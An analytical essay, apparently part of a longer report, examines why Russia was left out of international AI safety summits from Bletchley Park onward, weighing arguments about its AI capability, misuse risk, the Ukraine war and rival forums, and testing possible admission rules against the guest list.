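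The United States and China, the two most powerful countries in AI, have begun to discuss its risks with each other. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

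Only the United States and China are taking part in these talks, so Russia is absent, as are Britain, France and India. The two are negotiating as the countries with the strongest AI companies, and Russia has no company of that rank.

France organised a smaller initiative, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to have AI models tested by outsiders "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. Russia did not sign, nor did the United States or China. Only six governments signed, so we can infer almost nothing from Russia's absence about whether France wanted it to take part.

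### What Russia was already doing before 2023

Most of what Russia has done on AI since the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 continues what it was doing before, though some people argue that its exclusion strengthened rival forums. In 2017 Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and added that it would be undesirable for anyone to gain a monopoly. In 2021 Russia joined the other members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in adopting a recommendation on the ethics of AI. In June 2022 the BRICS leaders, including Putin, called for a common approach to governing AI.

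Russia's record on cybercrime is an even closer precedent. In December 2019, nearly four years before the first AI summit, Russia persuaded the General Assembly to start work on a new cybercrime treaty, despite opposition from the United States and the European Union. The vote was 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, almost the same as the result on AI seven years later.

Russia's absence from the summits may still have influenced its AI resolution, since a government with no seat at one meeting has more reason to put effort into others. Russia might have drafted the resolution differently, or later, if it had been helping to write summit declarations since 2023. However, no Russian official is known to have linked the resolution to the summits, and Russia went ahead with it nine months after taking part in the New Delhi summit.

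## The arguments for and against leaving Russia out

Commentators wrote a great deal about who should attend the AI summits, but nearly all of them focused on China. Very few addressed Russia directly, and those who did wrote only a few lines about it. Most of the arguments for and against excluding Russia therefore have to be adapted from the debate about China, and the people who made them might not agree that they apply to Russia.

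### Russia does not build frontier models

Sunak defended inviting China by calling it one of the leading AI powers. Russia would have struggled to meet that standard, although Sunak did not apply it to Russia himself. Its two main AI developers, the state-controlled bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex, released their first chatbots only in 2023.

Russian models have not caught up since. In September 2026 Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said they were about six months behind Chinese models, which he put about six months behind American ones, according to Computerra's *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей* (2026). Gref blamed a shortage of computing power. Chinese developers have more of it, so they can test more designs and training methods at once. Speakers at a Russian information-security conference that month expected the gap to widen for the same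 reason, according to BFM.ru's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»* (2026).

The estimate of six months may be too low, since Gref's bank makes one of the models, and the gap in hardware looks much larger. Huxiu's *消失的大国* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Russia's supercomputers have dropped out of the world's top hundred and that its factories can mass-produce chips only at 90 to 180 nanometres, roughly the standard of the early 2000s. The supercomputers that train Russian models predate the full-scale war and run on older chips from the American company Nvidia, according to AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters story. American sanctions have stopped imports of newer ones. Gref went to China in May 2026 to discuss buying the best Chinese chips, but the talks were inconclusive.

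Some Russians accept that this weakness keeps their country out of AI talks. Andrei Sidorov, a historian of international relations, said in September 2026 that Russia ought to take part in the American–Chinese dialogue on AI. But he explained that Trump negotiates with Xi because their countries lead in the technology, Vesti reported. He wanted Russian political parties to make AI a priority.

The main problem with this argument is that weakness in AI alone did not keep a country out. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all went to Bletchley Park, and none of them builds frontier models either. Russia's weakness may still explain why Britain felt no pressing need to invite it.

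### Harm without the best models

A government can also do damage with AI it did not build. The Bletchley Declaration warns about cyber attacks and says that frontier systems may "amplify" disinformation. Western governments have long accused Russia of both. In February 2024, three months after the summit, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that hackers linked to Russian military intelligence had used OpenAI's models to research satellite communications and radar.

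Russian users do not depend on American companies for access, either. Russian businesses are rapidly adopting Chinese models, which are cheaper and can run on servers inside Russia, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). Nothing suggests that these businesses are misusing the models, but a foreign developer has little control over a copy on someone else's server. A week before Bletchley Park, Petropoulos argued in *Without China onside, Sunak's global AI safety summit will be pointless* that people could cheaply copy a dangerous model and misuse it from anywhere. The article, in City A.M., was about China, but its reasoning would also support inviting Russia, which has weak models of its own and a record of cyber attacks.

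However, a seat at a summit would probably not have reduced this danger. The practical measures from Bletchley Park mostly concerned testing new models before and after release. If testing makes a model harder to misuse, it does so whether or not the misuser's government attended. A state that hacks or deceives on purpose already understands the risk. Talks with an adversary are more promising when both sides want to avoid an accident, such as losing control of a powerful system, but a country without frontier models is unlikely to cause the worst accidents.

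### The war in Ukraine and the Soviet precedent

One argument for leaving Russia out is that an invitation would have rewarded it with some status during its war against Ukraine. At Bletchley Park, Ukraine would also have had to discuss shared safety with a government that was bombing its cities. No writer appears to have made this argument about the AI summits, although journalists cited the invasion as the reason for Russia's exclusion from the military-AI conferences.

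Other guests might also have protested if Russia had attended. In April 2022 British, American and Canadian officials walked out of a G20 finance meeting when a Russian delegate spoke. Sunak, then Britain's finance minister, announced the British walkout. A similar walkout at Bletchley Park could have wrecked the joint declaration. Before the summit, Garfinkel and Heim gathered experts for a workshop at GovAI, a research organisation in Britain. Their paper, *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, reported a milder version of this worry about China, that inviting it might make other states and organisations less enthusiastic about attending.

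The best argument against leaving Russia out is that rivals have often negotiated about dangerous technology during wars. Petropoulos compared shutting out China to "disinviting the Soviets from the nuclear arms talks". Kampmark (2023) argued in *Foolish exclusions* that it would have been absurd to leave the Soviet Union out of discussions about atomic power after 1945, and criticised Britain for giving China a reduced role. Neither applied the comparison to Russia.

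Cold War history supports talking to a government at war. In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement limiting long-range nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam against American forces. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, President Carter asked the Senate to delay approving the next treaty. But in 1981, with Soviet troops still in Afghanistan, the two countries opened talks on missiles in Europe.

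Kampmark's example from the 1940s is less encouraging, because including a rival did not quickly produce an agreement. The Soviet Union took part in the UN talks on atomic energy but rejected the American plan for international control, and the first major treaty limiting nuclear tests came only in 1963.

The comparison also fits China better than Russia. The Soviet Union had one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, so a treaty without it would have been almost worthless. Russia has no comparable position in AI, though the precedent still applies directly to its nuclear weapons. In November 2026 Russia, the United States and China were discussing limits on the use of AI in nuclear arsenals, according to *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), a Moscow Times article relaying a South China Morning Post report. A month earlier, Kommersant reported that Putin had called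 limits on the use of AI in security a question of "humanity's survival". Other governments can therefore negotiate with Russia where they need its agreement without inviting it to a general summit on AI.

### Obstruction and secrets

Liz Truss's letter to Sunak is the closest thing to a published case for excluding a country like Russia, although it was only about China. She urged him to work with allies rather than "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy", according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). She wrote that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool for national security, and doubted that China would honour anything agreed at the summit, given its "cavalier attitude to international law". Kampmark quotes these passages to attack them.

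All of this would apply at least as easily to Russia, which had invaded Ukraine the year before. A new Russian law has since put domestic AI models under state control, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling* (2026). On the other hand, the Bletchley Declaration was not binding, so it contained little that an untrustworthy government could break.

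It is harder to say whether Russia would have obstructed the talks. Some of Garfinkel and Heim's experts worried that China's presence would increase disagreement and make people less willing to discuss certain subjects. Russia's record on AI weapons gives some reason to worry about it too. In 2026 it effectively blocked work in Geneva on a binding agreement about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, and helped to remove passages on human control from the text. The United States did the same, according to Lenta.ru's *Переговоры по урегулированию ИИ в военной сфере* (2026), which cites The Washington Post. If such obstruction were a reason to exclude Russia, it would also be a reason to exclude the United States.

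The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The AI summits give no one such a veto. France released the Paris declaration without American or British support, and Russia could not have prevented the others from signing either. It might still have got the text weakened at Bletchley Park, where Britain badly wanted broad agreement. Ian Hogarth, who led the British government's AI taskforce, put the consensus among 28 countries and the EU first in his list of the summit's achievements.

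The risk to secrets justified, at most, giving Russia a restricted place like China's. On the first day, the taskforce gave short demonstrations of AI risks. Kanjun Qiu, an AI company founder who attended, described one in which a language model invented people connected with a fake university, wrote everyday posts for them with misinformation mixed in, and wrote the code to set up a thousand profiles. British officials might well have preferred not to show this to the Russian government, but they had invited Chinese officials to the same summit, and a host can move its most sensitive discussions elsewhere. Garfinkel and Heim suggested that side meetings with fewer participants could partly solve the problem.

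### The last holdouts

The clearest published argument about Russia itself is in *On the UK Summit*, a November 2023 post by the American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on LessWrong, a forum that often discusses AI risk. Mowshowitz wrote that nearly every country with a large role in AI had signed the summit's declaration, and that the exception was Russia, and perhaps North Korea. He thought that "eventually China will not be enough" for a framework that could fully stop dangerous projects, and that other countries would want to bring in Russia and even North Korea.

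This argument supports including Russia at some point, but not necessarily in 2023. Mowshowitz called the summit a success without Russia, and added that China's full support would make the later task much easier. One of his readers replied more confidently, but without giving reasons, that if the United States and China agreed, Russia and North Korea "can and will be brought in line". AI100, a long-running Stanford University study of artificial intelligence, concluded in 2026 that rules on AI risks are possible only if the United States and China cooperate, Коммерсантъ reported.

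The most obvious way to bring Russia in line would be for the United States and China to agree not to supply it with advanced chips, which it cannot make itself. This would limit what Russia could build, but perhaps not for long. Petropoulos, arguing against relying on export controls to restrain China, wrote that developers were learning to use existing chips about 2.5 times more efficiently each year, so after three years they could train the same model with 64 chips instead of 1,000. By the same arithmetic, Russia's old supercomputers might eventually be able to train a model that was at the frontier in 2023, though by then the leading countries would be far ahead.

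Russia might also find computing power abroad. AsiaOne reported that a new decree lets Russian companies use foreign data centres if the security services approve. A bank in neighbouring Kazakhstan is ordering up to 300 servers with recent Nvidia chips, though Russian companies have not announced any plan to use those servers. If Russian companies do gain access to computing power abroad, persuading Russia to join an agreement will matter more than the reader's comment implies.

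Another commenter on the post objected to a summit with selected guests. "North Korea, Russia, and others are not in the room", the commenter wrote, and proposed a UN Security Council resolution on powerful AI instead. That would have included Russia but also given it a veto. Garfinkel and Heim doubted that the UN could make quick progress because of its structure.

### Rival forums

Leaving a country out may encourage it to build its own forums, or at least give it a grievance. Garfinkel and Heim argued that China would be more likely to adopt international rules if it could see itself as one of their creators, and that waiting until a later summit to invite it might be too late. They did not discuss Russia, but the same reasoning would suggest that three summits without Russia made it easier for Moscow to present AI rules as a Western project.

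Moscow does present them that way, but its complaint is not only about the West. In July 2026, Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov called it worrying that two countries, the United States and China, have 90% of the world's AI capacity, according to RT's *Алимов назвал настораживающей концентрацию 90% ИИ-мощностей в двух странах* (2026). Inviting Russia to Bletchley Park would not have changed that concentration.

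Exclusion may have sharpened Russia's rhetoric, but it is unlikely to have been an important cause of the rival forums. The best evidence for this is that China promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization even though it attended all three summits. A second forum does not necessarily draw countries away from the first, either. Kazakhstan joined both the Chinese organisation and Pax Silica, an American-led initiative, because it wanted technology from both powers and a say in the rules, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

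### Testing four possible admission rules

Britain never published a rule for admission to Bletchley Park, and it may not have had one. IAPS's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* described the meetings up to Paris as an "improvised sequence". But it is possible to work backwards and ask which rule would have admitted China, Ukraine and Rwanda while leaving out Russia. Four candidates follow from the arguments about Russia and China:

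- **Capability:** the country builds models at or near the frontier.
- **Capacity to cause harm:** its government could do serious damage abroad with AI, whoever built it.
- **Conduct:** it is not fighting a war of invasion that the UN General Assembly has condemned.
- **Shared values:** it is a democracy, or at least a close political partner trying to become one.

The table applies each rule to the situation in November 2023. Some of the entries are matters of judgement.

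| Rule | China | Russia | Ukraine | Rwanda | Same result as the Bletchley list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | In | Out | Out | Out | No |
| Capacity to cause harm | In | In | Doubtful | Out | No |
| Conduct | In | Out | In | In | Yes |
| Shared values | Out | Out | In | Doubtful | No |
| Capability or shared values | In | Out | In | Doubtful | Only if Rwanda qualifies on values |
| Actual list | In | Out | In | In | |

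AI capability alone doesn't explain who was invited, because Ukraine and Rwanda attended. A rule based only on shared values would have excluded China. The capacity to cause harm is the worst explanation, since that rule would have included Russia and excluded Rwanda.

Admitting countries for either AI capability or shared values comes closer to explaining the guest list. China would qualify on capability and Ukraine on values, while Russia would qualify on neither. But Rwanda attended, although Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, classed it as "not free". Saudi Arabia also attended, and it is neither a democracy nor a builder of frontier models.

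The conduct rule is the only one that gives the right result for all four countries, and only if it is drawn narrowly. The UN General Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine by 141 votes to 5 in March 2022. By the summer of 2023, UN experts had reported that Rwandan troops were fighting alongside a rebel group in eastern Congo, which Rwanda denied. A broader rule against military intervention might have excluded Rwanda too.

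Britain cannot have chosen guests by their conduct alone, because most countries would have qualified and it had only about 100 places. Conduct makes more sense as a second step, after Britain had picked guests for various reasons, such as China's technology, Ukraine's friendship or the need for African countries. It could then have excluded any that were fighting such a war. Together, these two steps match the actual invitations for these four countries.

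The test can rule out explanations more easily than it can prove one. Russia was the only one of the four absent, so the test fits any rule that excludes Russia but not the other three, including a simple ban on countries under broad British sanctions. India evidently applied no such rule in February 2026, when it admitted Russia while the war was still going on.
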